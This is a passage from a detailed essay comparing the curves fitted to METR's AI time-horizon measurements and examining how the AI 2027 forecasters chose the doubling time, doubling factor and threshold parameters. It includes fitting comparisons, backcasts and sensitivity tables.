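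Their caution about extra parameters is sound, but a high R² is not evidence against acceleration. The horizon grew more than 3,000-fold from GPT-2 to o3, and over so wide a range a straight line on a log scale fits almost any steadily rising curve with a high R². On titotal's log-quadratic curve, for example, the growth rate more than doubles in six years, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of evenly spaced points on the curve has an R² of about 0.99.

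titotal showed how much freedom a third parameter gives. The table compares the two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to METR's 80% horizons, calculated from the published parameters. Year 0 is the start of the AI 2027 forecast in 2025, and a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Year | Shrinking doublings | Log-quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.77 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
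| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 years of work | 197 hours |

Over the six years before the start, the curves are never more than about 13% apart.

No measurement of past models is precise enough to detect a 13% difference. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the ratios of GPT-5's horizon to those of two GPT-4 versions rose by factors of 2.4 and 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the old estimate's confidence interval. So a revision can be many times larger than the gap between two curves that forecast completely different futures, and still leave the average slope within its error range.

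### Errors in hours and errors in ratios

Some comparisons have seemed to find a clear winner because they treated the curves differently. In August 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, one analyst reported online that hyperbolic power laws fitted the horizons better than an exponential. Even the plain hyperbola (q = 1) had only a third of the exponential's mean squared error. The fitted singularity dates were 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3.

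A second analyst read the published code and found the reason. The code fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons but the exponential to the horizons' logarithms, then compared the errors in hours.

Least-squares fitting weights the same errors very differently on raw and logarithmic scales. Suppose a curve's estimate is 10% too high for a model with a two-hour horizon, an error of 12 minutes, and ten times the true value for a model with a two-second horizon, an error of 18 seconds. Because the method squares errors, the first counts 1,600 times as much as the second on the raw scale. On the logarithmic scale, where only ratios matter, the second counts about 580 times as much as the first. A curve fitted to logarithms will therefore usually look bad if an analyst judges it by its errors in hours, because those errors come almost entirely from the latest models.

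With the mismatch, the exponential's total error was 1.29, against 0.21 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When the second analyst fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had the lower error, at 0.107 against 0.141. A longer write-up by the same analyst gives 0.209 for the hyperbola, which is also higher than the exponential's 0.107. The exponential also had the lower error when both fits used logarithms. The first analyst agreed and corrected the post.

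Treating the curves alike removes the bias between them, but the choice of scale still affects the result. The exponential fitted to raw horizons doubles every 4.5 months, while METR's fit to logarithms doubles about every seven months, because the raw-scale fit depends almost entirely on the 2025 models. Fitting to logarithms is better if measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, as METR's wide intervals for its strongest models suggest.

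The original hyperbolic fits also hinted that growth was close to exponential. Their error kept falling as q increased up to 40, where each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the one before. The analyst had excluded values above 3 because exponents in physics are usually near 1, and because a model that could do month-long tasks seemed likely to be close to doing tasks of any length. The early singularity dates came more from those assumptions than from the data.

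The second analyst also tried other shapes. A double exponential looked almost the same as the exponential on past data and had a similar error, but it grew much faster afterwards. An S-curve had a lower error and grew much more slowly.

#### The S-curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, so the horizon's growth in hours per year would already have been slowing when they published in February 2026.

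They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is proportional to the quality of its base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each of these two components follows its own S-curve. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

Multiplying the components matters because their growth rates add. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as one part after another levels off, and then stops. Long exponential growth could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end if the breakthroughs stopped. They leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely another breakthrough as large as reasoning is, since this can't be determined from past horizons.

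Their table of errors is much weaker evidence. It gives each curve's mean squared error in predicting the horizons:

| Curve | What the fitting program optimised | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Errors in the raw horizon | 27 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Errors in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Base and reasoning as flexible splines | Probability of the task results | 512 |
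| Base and reasoning as exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The single S-curve scores best on the only measure it was fitted to minimise. The last row shows how misleading the comparison is. The model with two exponentials becomes an ordinary exponential when the boost from reasoning is close to zero, so it can fit the data at least as well as METR's curve does. Its error is still more than eight times as large, which must come from the different fitting methods. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested them only on the data used for fitting. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a finding.

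Later AI models have exceeded the ceiling of the single S-curve, which rules out the curve as fitted. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The releases of o3 and xAI's Grok 4 fall on either side of the inflection date, and METR's figures from that summer were 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 (collected in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). The ceiling must therefore be roughly 200 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, at 320 minutes on the new task suite and about 290 on the old one.

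The two-component model's projection held up only slightly longer. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. With a seven-month doubling time, that exponential gives a horizon of roughly five hours in July, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon could still plateau at some higher level, but these fits no longer give a reason to expect that soon.

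### Fitting the tasks and the trend together

The comparisons so far reduce each AI model to one number, its horizon, and fit a curve to those numbers. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead uses the results on individual tasks. Its statistical model has the same structure as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a difficulty for each task rather than each benchmark. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but two tasks that each take a human an hour can differ greatly in difficulty.

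Ability then follows a curve over release dates. Because a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The author tried a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off. The estimation is Bayesian, which means it starts from a *prior*, a spread of parameter values that seem plausible beforehand, and uses the data to narrow it.

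All four shapes fitted METR's results about equally well. The author compared them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points, which the author treats as a tie. The forecasts for the 50% horizon differ far more:

| Ability over time | One month of work (95% interval) | 125 years of work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
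| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The average dates from the straight line and the quadratic are ten months apart for a threshold of one month of work, and 31 months apart for a threshold of 125 years. The shape therefore matters much more to a forecaster with a high threshold. The levelling-off curve fits as well as the others but gives no date for either threshold.

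A tie on this kind of score is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test withholds one result at a time, as such tests normally do, the AI model's results on all the other tasks remain in the data and largely determine its estimated ability, so the curve over release dates hardly affects the prediction. Withholding every result from the latest few models would be a harder test and much closer to forecasting.

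In this analysis, only the power-law fit gives any hint of whether growth is faster or slower than exponential. A power law can represent either, and the estimates of its exponent did not support slower growth. The straight-line fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

The author also tried a formula with a finite-time singularity. The estimated singularity date stayed at its prior value, so the data contained no information about the date. The hyperbola fits help explain why. Each value of q gave an exact date, but raising q from 1 to 5 moved it from November 2025 to December 2027. An analyst who fixes q therefore gets a precise date from that assumption, but if q is left open, a distant singularity with a high q and a nearer one with a low q can produce similar histories.

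These intervals are all too narrow, as the author says, because the model treats the human time for each task as exactly known. A statistician who works with METR added in the comments that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. Estimates for the newest models and any evidence of a recent bend depend most on the longest tasks. The analysis also finds much shorter 80% horizons than METR does, which lowers the curve without changing its shape.

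A METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best over the whole period. When the author added the older models, the scores came even closer, to within about three points of each other. But the longer record had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well.

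### A bend or a break

The kink suggests that growth may have changed speed once instead of accelerating continuously.

*METR Time Horizons* argues for such a break, from about threefold growth per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year since. Like Kokotajlo, its author expects the faster pace to end once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute, so even a straight line at the new rate would be too steep for a long forecast.

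In 2025 the evidence for a change of pace was thin. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the full period and 172 days for models released since 2023, tested only on their longer tasks. The difference was within the margin of error. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, and recommended a formal test for a change of slope once more data were available. None of the reanalyses described here includes such a test. The Bayesian author considered a trend made of two straight lines but did not fit one, because the main dataset started at about the time of the kink and the full dataset took too long to run.

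Errors in the human times can also create apparent changes in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks but 62-fold on the repairs. They traced much of the difference to the easiest repairs, whose times were estimated, not measured. Repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes counted as 3.9 minutes in the analysis, but four of them took METR's contractors an average of 33 minutes. Understating the times for short tasks lowered the weaker models' horizons and made the whole trend steeper.

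The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes of human time could also explain some of the speed-up in 2023 and 2024. If it does, growth should have slowed once models left that stretch in early 2025, but it did not. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is at least four doublings in 13 months, or at most 3.25 months per doubling.

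A second change of pace may have come in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to help from AI.

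Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) discusses a third possibility besides a bend and a break, a single step upwards with the same rate of progress before and after it. Judging only by the models Anthropic has released, Mythos could be such a step. A step brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whereas a faster rate saves more time on more distant milestones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a step. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

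If AI's help caused the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the help increases. But the figure of 1.9 compares average rates before and after one date, so it fits both a sudden break in October 2025 and gradual acceleration around that date. Outsiders also have limited ways to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

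### Later models as a test

Data that arrived after a forecaster chose a curve test it better than a close fit to past data does. The next table starts every curve at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon in February 2025 and compares the curves with METR's later 50% horizons. The accelerating curve's first doubling takes 4.5 months, and its d is 0.9. The measured values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate METR's March 2026 correction.

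| Model | Months later | 7-month exponential | 4-month exponential | Accelerating curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 6.8 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.4 hours | At least 16 hours |

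An exponential with a seven-month doubling time has not fit 50% horizons since early 2025. To reach 16 hours by March 2026, it would have had to start at 4.4 hours in early 2025 instead of one. Even the low end of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is above the curve.

The four-month exponential and the accelerating curve are also too low, but by less than one doubling, and they are almost equal. With small parameter changes, both reach 16 hours in March 2026, the exponential with a doubling time of 3.25 months and the accelerating curve with d = 0.9 and a first doubling of 3.8 months. The fast growth of 2025 and early 2026 is therefore strong evidence for a short doubling time, but almost no evidence about whether doublings are still getting shorter.

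The 2025 evidence for a faster pace was weaker at 80% success than at 50%. The METR researcher who commented on the Bayesian analysis gave Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, the 80% horizon doubled every six months, while the 50% horizon doubled in under four. The six-month estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different task suites. Still, a forecaster whose threshold requires 80% reliability shouldn't assume that the 50% horizon's doubling time applies.

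Evidence from everyday work also points to slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend imply. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a different curve.

#### Six forecasts from June 2025

titotal's critique ended with six curves, each of which someone could defend as fitting the data if allowed to leave out certain models. titotal endorsed none of them. They now serve as a set of predictions, with dates for the two AI 2027 forecasters' threshold horizons at 80% success:

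| Curve | 1.5 months of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, earliest models left out | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI's help in research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Log-quadratic | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of ten hours | Never | Never |

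The two fastest curves were wrong: they predicted an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by the middle of 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, at the easier 50% level. The S-curve is still consistent with the data, although its ten-hour ceiling on the 80% horizon is arbitrary. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only three or four hours, well below that ceiling.

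The hyperbolic fits with q = 1, 2 and 3 have done no better than the fastest curves. Their singularity dates have all passed without an AI system that can complete tasks of any length. This rules out those three fits but not all hyperbolic curves, since a larger q moves the singularity later.

#### The pace of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario's chart included an accelerating line that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, and a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the line. The reader doubted that any later 2025 model would close the gap, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42 minutes, about a sixth of the charted value.

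However, the chart is not a fair test of the timelines model, because the model did not produce the line, as Lifland confirmed to titotal. The line was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The model's central accelerating curve, without counting AI's help with research, rises from 15 minutes to 65 minutes in nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 also fell short of that curve, but by much less.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. But Mowshowitz considers METR's later finding that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled to be several months ahead of the scenario. Time horizons and AI's contribution to research are separate predictions, so the scenario can be too fast about the first and too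 slow about the second.

#### When the curves will separate

The two repaired curves from the first test indicate roughly how long it will take to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. Both are at 16 hours in March 2026. By September 2026 the exponential is at 58 hours and the accelerating curve is at 99, and by March 2027 they are at about 210 and 1,240 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, so a single measurement that imprecise might not distinguish the curves even in March 2027, when they differ by a factor of six.

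Benjamin Todd estimates that the strongest available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours, which is lower than both curves' values for September 2026. But he inferred this from a capability index, and the two curves differ in how index points convert to horizons, so his estimate cannot be used to choose between them.

Direct measurements would need many tasks that take people hundreds of hours, with reliable human times for each. According to Newsroom America, METR had to estimate how long people would take on the longest tasks in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues say in the update's title that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

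## How forecasters set the parameter values

Only one input of the AI 2027 model, the present time horizon, came straight from a measurement. The two main forecasters chose the other values themselves, sometimes by weighing several measured trends and sometimes with almost no data. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published them with 80% intervals and brief reasons:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
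|---|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes, no interval | Same | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same | Judgement between measured trends |
| Weight on faster, plain and slower than exponential | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | Judgement |
| Doubling factor (d) | 0.9 if faster, 1.1 if slower, no interval | Same | Judgement |
| Threshold horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
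| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same | Past price falls, then a judgemental cut of about half |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same | Judgement |

Most of the intervals are lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends. Lifland's threshold interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, which gives a median of exactly ten years. The ends therefore affect the median more than they seem to. His median would have been a little over three years if the upper end had been 120 years instead.

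In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Model has more inputs, including projections of compute and staff, but its developers also say that they based some values on data and the rest on intuitive guesses.

### The first doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 4.5-month doubling time without a formula, as a compromise between slower and faster trends. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 and every 3.5 months from 2024. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, it doubled every 2.5 months from late 2023. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the longer trends more robust but noted that the recent ones were faster.

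titotal objected that a forecast covering several years needs the long-run doubling time, not the current one. Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had many stretches that were faster or slower than the overall trend, and a forecaster who started from a fast stretch would have extended a temporary burst. This is a fair warning about short records, but it assumes that the process behind the trend has not changed. If new training methods raised the pace in 2024, the older data describe a process that no longer exists. The results since early 2025 favour the recent trend, at least for 50% horizons.

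By December 2025 Lifland had moved the other way, to a median of 5.5 to 6 months, according to the AI Futures Project. He knew the latest trend was faster, at closer to four months. He has explained that he uses the slower value, with uncertainty around it, to allow for the possibility that AI companies were progressing faster only temporarily, through methods that would soon become too expensive to scale.

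### The threshold horizon

Lifland's threshold includes a large allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. In the write-up, the required horizon is six months, with an interval from one week to 12 years, if the best people set the times under strong incentives on a realistic range of tasks. It rises to ten years on an extended version of METR's suite, timed in METR's way. This factor of 20 adds 4.3 doublings. Slower human timings could account for much of the increase, since METR's contractors were far slower than experienced maintainers on repairs to METR's own code.

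Jurkovic's value of 1.5 months is one-eightieth of Lifland's, a difference of 6.3 doublings. The two forecasters agreed on the doubling time and nearly agreed on the shape weights, so they mainly disagreed about how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

Kokotajlo was also unsure how long a horizon the milestone required. When the AI Futures Model came out, he asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the milestone would need a 100-year horizon, a range of about ten doublings. In the project's 2026 updates, he lowered his own threshold from three years to one, which reduces the growth needed to reach it by 1.6 doublings.

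The April 2025 write-up also contained a second model, "benchmarks and gaps", which uses a lower horizon of about one month and adds separate periods for the other abilities a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was three months for handling large codebases and six for working without ready-made tests and other feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 11 and 18 months for the same two gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated most of these gaps much less rigorously than the time horizon. Splitting the threshold into parts makes the judgements easier to inspect, but the data needed to support them are still missing.

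The second model starts when AI systems reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The write-up described an S-curve, fitted to past scores, that reached this score in 2026. titotal found that the code never used the curve and instead took a range of dates from each forecaster. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their estimates and that adjusting a trend by judgement is reasonable. They clarified the write-up, and the AI Futures Model has no RE-Bench component.

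### Weights on the shapes

Lifland did not calculate his equal weights. He told AXRP that he had put much less work into the first model than into its successor.

The write-up cited one piece of data as evidence of acceleration, METR's 3.5-month doubling time for 2024 and 2025. But the same figure had already helped shorten the first doubling time. If the pace changed only once, in 2024, a shorter doubling time accounts for the whole change, and making each doubling shorter than the last adds acceleration that the evidence doesn't require. The argument from long-horizon skills avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recent trend.

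An early version also argued that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training, and xAI's Grok 3 after one month. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay suggests slower growth, if anything. METR dates models by their release, so if older models were finished long before release, the real interval between old and new models is longer than the chart shows. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

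The 10% weight on slower growth had even less support. The slower curve, with d = 1.1, fits the past badly. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, the horizon falls to zero 45 months earlier, in mid-2021, a year after GPT-3's release. The forecasters had not considered this when they chose the weight. The AI Futures Project still thinks that a poor fit to the past should not count heavily against slower growth, because the trend could change.

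### The blinded exercise

The write-up gave no reason for choosing a 10% reduction per doubling over 5% or 20%, although titotal found this to be one of the most influential values in the model. Lifland later admitted that the team had not spent much time comparing functions and had used a simple one.

In 2025 he tried to find out what value of d his own intuitions implied. He estimated how hard it would be for AI systems to make several fourfold jumps in time horizon, without knowing what value his answers would produce. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years gave about 0.7.

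Difficulty estimates can be converted to d by counting doublings. With a 40-hour working week, one week is 5.3 doublings above one hour. If each doubling is d times as hard as the last, the jump in weeks is d^5.3 times as hard as the jump in hours. With a d of 0.93, Lifland thought the jump in weeks was about 68% as hard as the jump in hours. With a d of 0.7 over the 5.6 doublings from one week to a 2,000-hour year, Lifland thought the jump in years was only about 13% as hard as the jump in weeks.

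No single d fits both answers. The table shows the effort needed to go from one hour to one week and from one week to one year, in multiples of the effort for the first doubling:

| Doubling factor | One hour to one week | One week to one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.92 throughout | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.93 up to one week, then 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 throughout | 2.8 | 0.4 |

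Lifland considers the formula too aggressive at short horizons because a value of d low enough to match his view of year-long projects would make the doublings between an hour and a week far too easy. He tried other functions but found none that was comparably simple and fitted his intuitions better, so the AI Futures Model still uses the formula, with a median d of 0.92. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends.

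With 0.92, the formula is close to his estimates for tasks of up to about a week, but accelerates less than they imply for longer tasks. The compromise makes his forecast more cautious than his intuitions about long projects would. He has also said that he raised d somewhat to allow for a possible shortage of training data for long tasks.

The blinding prevented Lifland from choosing answers to reach a preferred value of d, but the answers may still be inaccurate because they came only from his own experience of writing code. In the AI Futures Project response, he calls the exercise weak evidence in absolute terms but substantial compared with the other available evidence.

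### Running the curves backwards

A *backcast* extends a forecasting curve into the past and compares it with old measurements. The next table does this for GPT-3, released 57 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3's 80% horizon is about two seconds in METR's data. Every curve passes through 15 minutes at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the calculation leaves out AI's help with research.

| Doubling factor | GPT-3's horizon with a 4.5-month doubling time | With a 7-month doubling time |
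|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 0.95 | 1.2 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| 0.92 | 2.7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 0.9 | 4.1 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 0.7 | 43 seconds | 81 seconds |

The measurement favours a d between 0.92 and 0.95 if the doubling time in early 2025 was 4.5 months, and a plain exponential if it was seven months. A backcast therefore constrains the doubling time and d together. A forecaster who assumes fast progress now must also assume slower progress in the past, or the curve will give old models horizons that are far too short.

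The constraint depends on the accuracy of the old measurements. The AI Futures Project gives much less weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR measured them on very short tasks that seem different in kind from the rest. Lifland's intuition is that GPT-3's 80% horizon should be essentially zero. If it was far below two seconds, growth since 2020 was faster than in METR's data, and the long record is weaker evidence for a d below 1. Lifland can accept this because his case for acceleration is based on the conceptual arguments.

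#### Two errors that cancelled

titotal backcast the full AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's median values. The accelerating curve did not match METR's older results at all, and the exponential came closer without fitting well. The forecasters got a similar picture when they repeated the test with Lifland's values.

The result puzzled them because they expected the exponential to fail, since its doubling time was much shorter than the historical one. The error in the research multiplier caused the result by making AI research in earlier years too slow, which stretched both curves into the past. This compensated for the exponential's short doubling time but made the accelerating curve fail, because its doublings were already longer in earlier years.

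After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted much better. The exponential fitted the three earliest models worse and models from 2024 onwards better. The forecasters said the good fit was in significant part luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing, which would have exposed the error.

Because of this history, the fit is weak evidence for d = 0.9, but it is still a useful check. The table shows that d = 0.7 with a 4.5-month doubling time misses GPT-3 by a factor of more than 20. To keep such a low value, a forecaster would have to start the rapid acceleration at a later horizon.

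### The line on the AI 2027 chart

The forecasters adjusted the line on the AI 2027 website's chart to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the scenario, rather than taking it from the model. The line had a d of 0.85, according to the chart's caption.

Some time after titotal's critique, it was discovered that the code had not drawn the curve described in the caption. It made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so if the code counted in seconds, for example, successive steps would take the horizon from 4 seconds to 16, then 256, then 65,536 (about 18 hours).

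titotal had already noticed a symptom. On the published line, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, but going from 16 to 30 seconds took only about a year. That is a reduction of a third, not 15%. A logarithm of the horizon in seconds would produce the same reduction.

It would also explain the line's shape. On that assumption, the doubling from 30 minutes to an hour takes 11% less time than the one before, and near one month of work the reduction is about 6%. The line therefore bent most sharply among early models and straightened as it extended into the future. A straighter line must be higher beforehand to reach the milestone on time. When the forecasters compared the curves, the published line was above the intended one in 2025 and at the edge of the range of the model's simulations, but the two lines were close at the start of 2027.

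The chart also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, an error that later versions corrected, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that these two models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal replied that the chart still included GPT-3.5, at eight seconds, and that restoring the missing models made the curve look worse.

When new models landed near the chart's line, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, had shared versions of the chart as early support for the scenario. The forecasters later argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker, because the model's central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have looked even better beside it. They also conceded that those results were mostly evidence about the doubling time, not about whether growth was superexponential.

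### Fixed values, mixtures and late acceleration

After choosing central values, a forecaster must decide how to represent uncertainty about them. The AI 2027 model drew most inputs from distributions but used single values for d and the present horizon, and titotal criticised both choices. Lifland agreed that the model could have used an interval for the present horizon but expected this to have little effect on the result.

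A fixed starting value has become harder to defend as models have improved. According to METR (2026), error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or two doublings in total. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old task suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which spans three and a half doublings.

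Lifland's mid-2025 update replaced the fixed d with a distribution. The AI Futures Model also replaces the separate exponential and superexponential cases with one continuous range of d. Its median d of 0.92 gives the typical simulation more acceleration than before, even though 0.92 means slightly slower growth than the earlier value of 0.9. In the old mixture, 0.9 applied to only 45% of simulations, and the median across all of them was exactly 1.

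Lifland now puts about 90% weight on superexponential growth, but that includes some very weak acceleration. He gave AXRP the example of d = 0.99, which is technically superexponential but has too few doublings for the acceleration to build up. Ten doublings at 0.99 take 9.6 times as long as the first, compared with 10 times on a plain exponential and 7.1 times at 0.92. Readers therefore learn little about a forecast from its probability of superexponential growth unless they also know the spread of d. If a roughly symmetrical distribution has a median of 0.92 and 10% of it lies at or above 1, another 10% lies below about 0.84, where ten doublings take only about five times as long as the first.

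Late acceleration is harder to represent. Lifland's exercise suggests that d should decrease somewhere between time horizons of weeks and months. Soon after publishing AI 2027, he said that the model would ideally give growth some chance of becoming superexponential after each doubling, but he had not had time to build this. His mid-2025 update introduced a delayed start, but the AI Futures Model returned to the simple formula. A delayed start fits his reasoning better but requires another parameter, the horizon at which acceleration begins, and there is even less evidence for its value than for that of d.

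Kokotajlo has also raised the possibility of modeling a yearly chance that a new approach to AI changes the slope of the trend. This would fit a history of sudden breaks better than a smooth curve does, but the forecaster would have to guess how often breaks occur and how large they are.

The choice of curve can also affect the choice of threshold. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he might not keep his other values if he switched to an exponential, because the switch would change how he interprets long horizons, and therefore the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs. If later doublings get much easier, ten years of work may be only slightly harder for an AI than one year, so a high threshold adds little difficulty. On an exponential, each late doubling requires as much progress as each early one. Changing d with the threshold fixed shows how the formula behaves, but a forecaster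 who changed their mind about d might reasonably change the threshold too.

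## How far each parameter moves the forecast date

The shrinking-doublings formula, t = T0 × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d), lets us change one input at a time. The next table uses the AI 2027 model's central starting values: an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research. The thresholds, with doublings counted from 15 minutes, are Jurkovic's 1.5 months of work (256 hours, 10 doublings), Lifland's ten years (20,000 hours, 16.3 doublings) and the 1,200 years at the top of Lifland's 80% interval (23.2 doublings). Entries are in months.

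| Doubling factor (d) | 1.5 months of work | Ten years | 1,200 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 72 | 168 | 365 | None |
| 1 (exponential) | 45 | 73 | 104 | None |
| 0.95 | 36 | 51 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 32 | 42 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 24 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The first small amount of acceleration brings the forecast date forward the most. Lowering d from 1 to 0.95 brings the ten-year threshold forward by 22 months, lowering it to 0.9 by another 14, and lowering it to 0.85 by another nine. The choice between a plain exponential and d = 0.95 therefore affects the date more than the choice between 0.9 and 0.85. Slower growth has an even larger effect. With d = 1.1, to which both AI 2027 forecasters gave 10% of their weight, the wait for the ten-year threshold is 14 years.

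### Threshold and doubling time

On a plain exponential, raising the threshold from 1.5 months of work to ten years adds 28 months, because each of the 6.3 extra doublings takes 4.5 months. With d = 0.9 it adds less than eight months, because the doublings are shorter by then. The eleventh takes 1.6 months and the sixteenth takes 0.9. Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be therefore moves the forecast date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only a few months on their accelerating curve.

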